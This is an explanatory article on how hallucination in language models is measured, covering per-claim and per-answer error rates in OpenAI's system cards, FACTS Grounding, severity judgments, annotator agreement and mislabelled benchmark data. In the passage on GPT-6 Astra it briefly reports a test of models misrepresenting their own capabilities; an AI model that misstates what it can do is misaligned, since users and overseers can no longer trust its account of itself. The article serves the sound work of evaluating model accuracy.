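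Errors may also cluster in fewer answers, since a model that confuses two people with the same name, or relies on one bad web page, can get several claims wrong at once. But clustering can't plausibly explain the whole gap, so the restriction to major errors must account for much of it. By these figures, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.34 errors per answer. If all of these had been major and had fallen in only 4.8 percent of answers, each of those answers would have contained about seven errors, nearly as many as an average answer has claims.

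Variation in answer length has a similar effect to clustering. If half of o3's answers contained one claim and the other half about 17, the formula would predict an error in 51 percent of all answers, even with the same average length and error rate per claim.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of clustering because it applied the same standard to claims and to answers. GPT-4o wrote paragraphs answering 3,000 questions that each had a single right answer. The paragraphs averaged 4.3 claims that were vital to the question, and sources supported 73 percent of these vital claims. If errors had been independent, about 75 percent of the paragraphs would have contained at least one unsupported vital claim, but only 45 percent did. A difference in severity cannot explain this gap, so it must come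 from clustering and from variation in the number of vital claims.

The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement appears. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65 percent lower share of wrong claims and a 78 percent lower share of answers with a major error. The formula predicts a drop of only 58 percent in answers with any error. The larger drop in answers with a major error suggests that the new model's mistakes were less serious, or that more of them occurred in the same answers.

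### How the figures changed in later models

OpenAI kept both measures in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 in December. Lyubimova, writing for the technology site Aigazine, gives the results:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |

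Oddly, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims had fallen from 4.5 to 1.1 percent since August, while its share of answers with a major error had risen from 4.8 to 7.3 percent. Whether the model seems to have improved therefore depends on which measure a reader follows.

OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, so the model may have changed. But a more accurate model alone would not explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions. If an average answer still contained 7.5 claims, an error rate of 1.1 percent would mean about 8 errors per 100 answers. Nearly nine in ten of those errors would have to be major, and each in a different answer, to produce the published 7.3 percent. More likely, the answers contained many more claims, the grader split them into smaller claims, or it called more errors major, but the two percentages alone are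 not enough to tell which.

News reports made the figures harder to interpret. The Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had an "average hallucination rate" of 10.9 percent, or 5.8 percent with web access. The 5.8 percent figure matches the share of answers with a major error, while only 0.8 percent of claims were wrong. OpenAI reported a "hallucination rate" below 1 percent for the same model in five subject areas, including law and tax, presumably meaning the share of claims that were wrong.

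In 2026 OpenAI changed both the prompts and the label:

| System card | Prompts | An answer counts if it contains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative ChatGPT conversations | At least one major error |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative ChatGPT conversations | At least one major error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Conversations heavy in facts, errors reported by users, and high-stakes questions | At least one factual error |
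| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Errors reported by users | Any error |

Removing "major" makes the label stricter and more sensitive to answer length, because one small error is now enough for the whole answer to fail. The prompts are also deliberately difficult. OpenAI warns in both 2026 cards that the rates don't estimate how often ChatGPT hallucinates in ordinary use, so they can't continue the series that began with GPT-5.

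OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a second label that records whether the model repeats the specific error the user reported. Extra claims should affect this label much less, because the grader checks for one known error rather than any error. A model can still pass this check if it makes a different mistake, so using both labels is sensible. According to OpenAI, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, with the clearest gains when the models had little time to reason.

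Mowshowitz points out that tests built from reported errors should give any new model a small advantage, because they use conversations in which an earlier model is known to have failed. Even an equally inaccurate new model would probably get some of them right and make its mistakes elsewhere.

The most prominent hallucination figure for Astra may measure how often the model claims abilities it doesn't have, rather than how often it makes factual errors. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a table of alignment results that lists 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", which it doesn't define. The announcement also describes a test of "capability hallucination", in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so these may well be results from the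 same test.

Researchers outside the company could not easily settle the question. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who complained that the system card gave "barely any details" about the benchmark and omitted even the number of test items. By the day after the launch, OpenAI had changed Astra's figure from 2 percent back to 4.2 percent.

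### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, gives every long answer a single label. Each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens on a subject such as finance, medicine or law. The model must answer using only the document. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, and Google DeepMind keeps about half of them private so that developers can't train their models on them.

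Judge models mark each answer in two steps. They first check whether it adequately addresses the request, and disqualify it if it doesn't. They then check whether the document supports everything in the answer that needs support. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both steps. The original version of the benchmark averaged the scores from three judges, made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because a model may give higher scores to answers from its own family. The second version, part of the FACTS Leaderboard from December 2025, uses improved judges.

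The first step keeps a model from scoring well by leaving information out. Without it, a model asked to compare two contracts could copy one sentence from the document and stop, and the document would support its entire answer. Wanner and colleagues found that a label based only on errors rewards this kind of omission. They had GPT-4o remove the most important information from its own answers. The share of answers with an unsupported vital claim then fell from 45 to 42 percent for questions with a single right answer, and from 53 to 45 percent for open-ended requests such as biographies. The answers were less useful but scored better because they contained fewer claims that could be unsupported.

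Checking that the answer addresses the request doesn't remove the effect of length, however, because an adequate answer with 10 claims still has fewer chances to fail than a thorough one with 50. Averaging the results of several judges doesn't correct their accumulated mistakes either. If each of three judges wrongly labeled 70 percent of flawless long answers as hallucinated, the average would also be 70 percent.

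FACTS Grounding also requires faithfulness, so an otherwise perfect answer can fail because of one true claim that the source doesn't support. Its score therefore doesn't measure the share of answers without false statements.

### Who decides that an error is major

People call an error major for at least three reasons: the claim is far from the truth, it is central to the question, or someone could get hurt by believing it. These reasons often conflict. Getting a bridge's opening date wrong by three years is a small error, but it ruins the answer if the question was when the bridge opened. In an answer about a drug's history, a passing remark about the dose for children isn't central, but a tenfold mistake in it could kill someone.

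In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, the grading model decided which errors were major. People can also judge severity. The GPT-5 system card reports that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on one category of forbidden sexual content, and that OpenAI's researchers then read the failures and judged them to be of low severity. They may well have been right, but a developer who considers severity only after a bad result has a reason to find the failures minor. The judgment would be more convincing if the developer wrote down the severity scale before testing and applied it to every model, including the older ones.

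Wanner and colleagues focus on how central a claim is. For their VITAL metrics, GPT-4o ranks an answer's claims by importance to the question, regardless of whether they are true, and labels each one vital, okay or less important. One metric is the share of vital claims that are supported. Another is a yes-or-no label, under which an answer fails if any vital claim is unsupported.

To test these metrics, they collected answers to 6,733 questions and requests and had GPT-4o falsify the most important piece of information in each answer. For example, the altered answer to a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to begins by calling him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache, and the rest of the paragraph is unchanged. The table compares the original and falsified answers.

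| Measure | Single-answer questions: original → falsified | Open-ended requests: original → falsified |
|---|---|---|
| All claims with support (FActScore) | 82.6% → 76.6% | 83.6% → 78.8% |
| Vital claims with support | 72.8% → 48.7% | 82.7% → 75.4% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% → 89.5% | 52.7% → 73.8% |

FActScore fell by only 6 points on single-answer questions, although the falsified answers were wrong about what the user had asked. The share of vital claims with support fell by 24 points, and the yes-or-no label caught about 90 percent of the falsified answers. This is good evidence that a metric should account for the importance of each claim.

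But the label also flagged 45 percent of the original answers. Some of those probably contained real errors, while others may have contained true claims that the sources omitted. The label would produce many false alarms if used to find answers with a falsified key fact. If one answer in ten had been falsified, only about 18 percent of the flagged answers would be falsified.

The metrics work less well on open-ended requests, because it is unclear which fact about a person's life matters most. GPT-4o labelled 11.3 claims per answer as vital for these requests and 4.3 for single-answer questions. Much of the length effect therefore remains even when the label covers only vital claims.

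A benchmark could instead weight claims by importance, so that an error in a vital claim lowers the score more than an error in a minor one. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily down the ranking, but they considered this too strong an assumption for most cases. They don't settle how to choose better weights, but suggest that the choice depends on users' preferences and perhaps on the topic. Weights based on the question would also miss the mistake about the children's dose, because GPT-4o would presumably rank that remark near the bottom. A benchmark for medical answers therefore needs a separate judgement about harm.

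### When one label is enough

The best argument for a yes-or-no label is that people often use an answer as a whole. An answer with 39 correct statements and one wrong dose has an error rate of 2.5 percent, which makes it sound nearly perfect, but a patient who takes that dose gets no benefit from the correct statements.

The any-bad-claim rule also avoids two weaknesses of percentage scores. An answer with a wrong date fails no matter how finely a checker splits the sentence into claims, and adding obvious facts can't make it pass.

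A failed answer is also easy to audit if the judge has to quote the claim it objects to. A reviewer can look up that claim and confirm or overturn the verdict without first agreeing on a complete list of claims. Auditing a passed answer takes more work because the reviewer has to read the whole answer to be sure the judge missed nothing.

These advantages are greatest when the answers are short or similar in length, the judge rarely objects to true claims, and the benchmark defines what counts as a serious error. Under those conditions, a violation rate is a good estimate of how often a user will receive a seriously wrong answer. A hospital needs to know this before it lets a chatbot answer patients' questions.

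The label is much weaker evidence that one model is more accurate than another unless readers also know how much each model wrote. Publishing the average number of claims per answer would help a lot. If a new model's violation rate fell from 33 to 18 percent while its answers shrank from 20 claims to 10, readers could see from the length formula that a constant error rate of 2 percent per claim would produce the same fall.

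## How far people agree on the label

Published figures for how far people agree on hallucination labels range from nearly perfect to no better than chance. The tasks behind these figures differed in what people labeled, which definition they applied and what evidence they had.

### Agreement on different tasks

The highest agreement figures come from short questions with verified gold answers. *Halluscoring 2026* describes two Arabic datasets, HalluScore and HalluTruthQA. For HalluScore, two annotators checked 14,059 answers from 17 models against verified gold answers and supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the models. For HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 on the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 on the narrow type.

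Agreement tends to be lower when labellers must find or weigh evidence themselves. The two people who labelled answers for Valjakka and colleagues reached a κ of 0.81, while the two who judged web evidence for Amatya and colleagues reached 0.50. The students who tested HalluHard's judge agreed on about 93 percent of claims, a figure not corrected for chance.

People agreed 75 percent of the time with the web-browsing grader that checked the GPT-5 models' answers. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since a program can search for longer than a person will. But OpenAI doesn't report how often each side was right, which would be more informative than the 75 percent.

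The lowest agreement figure is for Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in 14 languages made for a competition at SemEval 2025. Its annotators highlighted the hallucinated parts of each answer. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated agreement token by token for the Chinese answers and found that pairs of annotators agreed 46 percent of the time on average.

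The table sets some of these figures beside one from *FaithBench*, the benchmark of summaries. The symbol α stands for Krippendorff's alpha.

| Task | What people labelled | What counted against it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScore | Whole answer | An unsupported or fabricated claim presented as fact | κ = 0.94 to 0.98 |
| HalluTruthQA | Whole answer | Any incorrect, fabricated, unsupported or misleading claim | κ = 0.92 |
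| *FaithBench* | Whole summary | An unsupported or contradicted claim that readers would not welcome | α = 0.68 |
| OpenAI's grader check | One claim | A factual error | 75% (uncorrected) |
| Mu-SHROOM, Chinese | One token | Being part of a hallucination | 46% (uncorrected) |

### Why the figures can't be ranked

Some of the figures in the last column are corrected for chance and others aren't, and the correction depends heavily on how common violations are. The column is therefore not a reliable ranking of tasks from easy to hard.

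Suppose two people label 100 answers and agree on 90. If each marks 50 answers as violations, they would agree on 50 by chance, so κ is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. If each marks only 10, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82), so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

| | Each marks 50 | Each marks 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say violation | 45 | 5 |
| Only one says violation | 10 | 10 |
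| Neither says violation | 45 | 85 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The lower κ reflects a real problem. In the right-hand column, at least one labeller objected to 15 answers, but both objected to only five of them, so a list of violations for further study would be mostly in dispute. The labellers weren't necessarily more careless, since they disagreed about 10 answers in both cases. As models improve and violations become rarer, κ will tend to fall even if people label just as carefully.

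HalluScore kept questions that consistently triggered hallucinations, which probably raised its κ. The same two annotators might have had a lower κ on a random sample of easy questions.

OpenAI's 75 percent agreement is hard to interpret for the same reason. In ChatGPT conversations, the grader found errors in 4.5 to 12.9 percent of claims, depending on the model. If the grader and the people had each flagged at most 10 percent of the claims in the human check, they would have disagreed on at most 20 percent, but they disagreed on 25 percent. The sample therefore probably contained more flagged claims than ordinary answers do. Nobody can convert the 75 percent into a κ without knowing how many it contained.

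Agreement also depends on whether people label whole answers or single claims. Two people may both label the answer about the Harrow Street Bridge a violation, one because of the opening date and the other because of the crowd, so they agree about the answer but disagree about both claims. Two people can also agree about 39 of an answer's 40 claims and still label the answer differently under the any-bad-claim rule, because they disagree about the remaining claim.

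Some agreement figures also come from annotators who had discussed their labels with each other. FaithBench's annotators first worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes as low as zero. They then discussed their differences, though they could keep their labels if they were confident. Agreement rose considerably, but the later figure measures what a group can settle by discussion, so it isn't comparable to κ for two people working separately.

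### What people disagree about

Some disagreements occur because one person missed an error. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators to label answers based on documents of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77 percent of the time. When two annotators chose the same label, that label was right 89 percent of the time.

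A second opinion clearly helps, but less than it would if annotators made mistakes independently. If they did, and had only one wrong label to choose from, two annotators who were each right 77 percent of the time would be right in about 92 percent of the cases where they agreed. These annotators had three wrong labels, so they should have made matching mistakes even less often. Some sentences evidently misled both annotators in the same way.

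Other disagreements remain however carefully people read. Ehud Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025) collects examples from research on generated text. In one, a report on a basketball game includes the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage". Some readers took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others took it to mean two, and only some of them considered the sentence a hallucination. Another example describes a tourist attraction 10 kilometres away as "close", which might be fair to a driver but misleading to somebody on foot. Asking more people would give a more precise estimate of how readers divide over these sentences, but it wouldn't settle what the words mean.

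People can also agree on the facts and the wording but apply different standards. A game report says that Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies, and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. The sentence is literally true, but most readers would wrongly conclude that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would count any statement that misleads readers in this way as a hallucination, while a labeller who checks only whether each claim is true would pass it.

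One HalluScore question is about the year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. According to the gold answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. One model's answer was "In the year 1945", which the annotators labelled as hallucinated. The year is right, but the answer leaves the question's false premise uncorrected. A written rule on whether such answers count as hallucinations would let annotators label them consistently.

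Finally, people differ over how much a reader may infer. A commenter on Reiter's post points out that a summary of a patient's notes may fairly add that the patient depends on insulin if the notes mention type 1 diabetes, but not if they mention type 2. A labeller without medical knowledge might accept both additions or reject both. Reiter also mentions inferences that are likely but not certain, for which even experts need a rule about how likely an inference must be to be accepted.

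One of his examples shows a problem with checking claims one at a time. A summary of a medical consultation contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". At least one of these must be false, so the summary fails under the any-bad-claim rule, even if no record shows which one is false and a labeller has to mark each claim as undecided. The formula in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* requires a particular claim to be false, so the summary would pass if both claims were unknown. A checker needs to compare the claims with each other as well as with the reference.

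### Labels for borderline cases

*FaithBench* (released in 2024, formally published in 2025) lets annotators record some of these disputes. They highlight each suspect part of a summary, explain their reasoning and choose one of three labels: "unwanted" for clear hallucinations that readers would object to, "benign" for clear additions that a reader would accept, and "questionable" for cases that people may judge differently.

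Eleven annotators took part, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations. At least two labelled each summary, which received the worst label that an annotator had given any part of it. The labels, from best to worst, were consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted.

Agreement among the experts was 0.748 on the distinction between consistent and unwanted summaries, 0.679 when benign summaries counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third category. The experts therefore agreed fairly well on the clear cases but much less on which cases were unclear.

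How the borderline labels are counted can change a model's rank. The table gives the share of each model's summaries counted as hallucinated under three rules, and the model's rank among the ten tested.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
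| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |

The change at the top amounts to only about two summaries. Claude falls further, clearly because the worst label for 21 percent of its summaries was "benign". How well Claude does depends mainly on whether the benchmark's makers want to penalise harmless additions.

The rates are high because the benchmark consists mostly of hard cases. Its makers ran five automatic detectors on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and chose passages whose summaries the detectors disagreed about. They then tested twelve detectors against the human labels, counting questionable summaries as hallucinated. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching hallucinated summaries and accepting good ones, was between 45 and 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

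When detectors disagree about a summary, some of them must be wrong, so a test made of such summaries will produce low scores. Detectors still did rather poorly on later benchmarks, which didn't select cases this way. On TRIVIA+, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, the best detector classified about 76 percent of the answers correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would have classified roughly 65 percent correctly.

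Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on HalluScore, but the best detector gave a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one only 77 percent of the time. The annotators had the gold answer, while the detector was given only the question and the model's answer. High agreement between people shows that they label answers consistently when they have the evidence, but a detector may have none of it.

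### When the test set's labels are wrong

Researchers usually treat a published benchmark's labels as correct. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked how far those labels can be trusted. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each with a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. They had already used a language model to discard statements that were unverifiable or unclear on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation."

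Reading everything would have taken too long, so they looked for suspicious labels automatically:

1. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts.
2. Where a model's verdict differed from the human label, three judge models assessed whether its explanation was complete, coherent and sound.
3. Examples with an explanation that passed all three checks went to people. There were 344 of them, about a fifth of the total.

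Two of the researchers then spent about four minutes on each example, judging whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was open to debate. At first they agreed on only 52.4 percent of the cases. After reviewing their differences, they concluded that 117 examples had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were mistakes by the model. So 6.7 percent of the 1,749 labels were wrong and another 9.1 percent were debatable. The true shares may be higher, because nobody inspected the other four-fifths of the examples.

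Context caused the largest share of the ambiguity, at 38 percent. For example, a document might give only a surname while the statement gives the full name. Unclear language accounted for 30 percent, and missing background knowledge for 20 percent. In one case, a reader had to know that "United" and "Red Devils" both refer to Manchester United. Another 10 percent involved numbers, such as whether 1,000 is an acceptable version of 1,000.3.

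Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the checkers. The scores below are macro-F1.

| Checker | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specially for checking, had appeared to beat o1, a much larger reasoning model. With the cleaned labels, it was 4 points behind. Part of this change may come from the cleaning method, which could correct a label only if a large language model had flagged it. If large models make the same mistakes, wrong labels that none of them flagged would have stayed in the test. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that flagged the suspicious labels, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

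The same selection probably explains the low scores on the ambiguous examples. Against the original labels, o1 scored 9.4 and a small Llama model scored 13.5, though guessing would give about 50. Every example was included because at least one strong model had rejected its label with a plausible explanation, so similar models were bound to score badly. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that benchmarks treat ambiguous cases in different ways.

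Chen and colleagues deliberately added errors to labels they trusted. In the first round of labeling for TRIVIA+, two people labeled each sentence. Two more joined if they disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then dropped the least accurate annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers. An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a claim that needed support and the document either contradicted that claim or didn't mention it.

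They then scored the same detectors against several faulty versions of the test labels. One version had random errors in 15 percent of its labels. Another had the same share of errors, but its wrong labels came from annotators whom the majority had outvoted. A third consisted of labels from a language model. The table gives each detector's apparent accuracy.

| Detector | Trusted labels | Random errors | Outvoted labels | Language model's labels |
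|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 74.9% | 66.4% | 70.7% | not scored |
| The same judge with three examples | 73.8% | 65.6% | 68.4% | 93.0% |
| Smaller model trained on the task | 72.7% | 60.5% | 66.5% | 68.5% |

Random label errors lower a detector's measured accuracy by a predictable amount. A detector's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. For a detector that is right 74.9 percent of the time, with 15 percent of labels wrong, that gives 0.749 × 0.85 + 0.251 × 0.15, or about 67 percent, close to the measured 66.4. Outvoted labels lowered measured accuracy less, probably because they were on difficult sentences that the detectors often got wrong anyway.

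The language model's labels had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. They were right 74.9 percent of the time, the same as the judge in the first row, so they were almost certainly that judge's own verdicts. The detector in the second row is the same judge with three examples added to its prompt. It appeared to be 93 percent accurate because the test largely compared the judge with itself. The smaller model, which had no such advantage, scored lower on these labels than on the trusted ones.

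Errors in training labels did less harm. They reduced the smaller model's F1 score from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64, and hardly affected detectors that used only a few labelled examples. In this experiment, random errors did about as much damage as errors that depend on the answer, which Chen and colleagues single out in their introduction as the harmful kind.

In practice, a detector can easily be scored against labels from the model it is built on. *HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) presents a detector that uses a model's internal states as well as its answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied most of the information for the labels, though a program could revise them after comparing the answers with the gold ones. The detector is a trained version of the same Qwen model. Its advantage over a version that uses only the text is fairly convincing, because both are built on Qwen. The comparison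 with unrelated detectors is weaker evidence, since some of the lead may come from the detector and the labels sharing Qwen's biases. A sample of human labels would help show how much of that lead comes from better detection.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

Benchmarks can preserve the minority's view. Mu-SHROOM records, for each token, the share of annotators who marked it as part of a hallucination. It also gives each token a yes-or-no label, which is yes if a majority marked it. Benchmark makers can compare the text a detector highlights with the majority's highlighting by overlap, which is the number of tokens both marked divided by the number either marked. If the detector gives probabilities, they can instead compare those with the shares of annotators.

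Measuring agreement by how much the highlighted text overlaps can make annotators appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose one annotator highlights "1934" in a sentence about a bridge and another highlights "opened in 1934". They have found the same error, but if each word is a token, their overlap is one third. In Mu-SHROOM, annotators sometimes marked part of a word, or marked a percent sign in one place and not in another.

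Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore had people correct the answers instead. Forty participants rewrote 150 of the Chinese answers with the help of Google or GPT-4o. Four people rewrote each answer, and the text they deleted counted as hallucinated. Agreement between pairs of people rose from 46 to 76 percent. The table shows how the average number of tokens counted as hallucinated depends on how many people had to mark or delete them.

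| Required share of annotators | Highlighting | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Rewriting seems to produce more consistent labels, though the comparison is rough. The highlighters were different people using different tools, and with up to six per answer, they were less likely to all agree. The 46 percent is also suspiciously low, since people tossing a coin for each token would agree half the time. Some annotators may have highlighted nearly everything and others almost nothing, or the calculation may have left out tokens that nobody marked.

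Deleted text isn't always false, either. One model named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film as a director and added that it had won the Palme d'Or. A participant corrected the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but the sentence no longer belonged in an answer about *Lights Out*.

Each person took about four minutes to rewrite an answer, so the four people together spent about 16 minutes on each one. Each received about $5.50 for 15 answers, which comes to roughly $1.50 per answer for all four. That is affordable for a few hundred answers but expensive for hundreds of thousands.

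When a benchmark turns highlighted text into one label for the answer, it is safer to keep each annotator's record and count how many marked anything than to fail an answer only if a majority marked the same token. Requiring a majority on one token can go wrong when annotators object to different things. If three annotators highlight only the opening date and three others highlight only the crowd, neither error has a majority, although all six think the answer contains a hallucination.

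Graded labels record how serious a problem is or how sure the labeller is. Reiter mentions research that separates critical errors in medical summaries from non-critical ones. Wrongly saying that a patient was vomiting could change the treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably wouldn't. Benchmark makers can average the grades, or measure agreement with weighted κ, which treats a disagreement between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between opposite ends of the scale. To turn the grades into yes-or-no labels, they choose the grade at which an answer fails.

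More labels give annotators more distinctions to learn, and they agree on fewer of them. It helps to grade one thing at a time. FaithBench's scale puts "questionable" above "benign", but "questionable" describes doubt and "benign" describes harmlessness, so an annotator who is unsure about a harmless detail has no obvious label to choose. Two short questions, one about certainty and one about harm, would avoid this.

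The easiest addition is a "cannot tell" label. When OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models on prompts that call for long answers, its grader could mark each claim as true, false or unsure. A benchmark with such a label can report the share of undecided claims separately. But a tired labeller may use it to avoid searching. Asking for a reason, such as "no source found" or "sources conflict", makes this harder and shows which cases an expert might still settle.

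With a yes-or-no label, "cannot tell" has to be counted as either yes or no. Zhao and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated when their judge cannot establish whether it is correct. That is reasonable for short questions with known answers. In a long answer about an obscure bridge, it would count every claim the records don't cover as an error by the model.

If a benchmark has kept the share of annotators who object to an answer, the cut-off can depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose that letting a bad answer through costs m, rejecting a good one costs w, and a share q of annotators consider the answer bad. Treating q as the probability that it is bad, rejection is cheaper when qm is greater than (1 − q)w, or:

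q > w / (w + m)

If missing a violation is four times as bad as raising a false alarm, an answer should fail once q, the share of annotators who object, exceeds 20 percent. This rule works reasonably well for words like "close", where q estimates how many readers would feel misled, but badly for errors that most people overlook. If only one annotator in ten finds the council record that disproves a claim, q is 10 percent and the answer passes, even though the claim is false.
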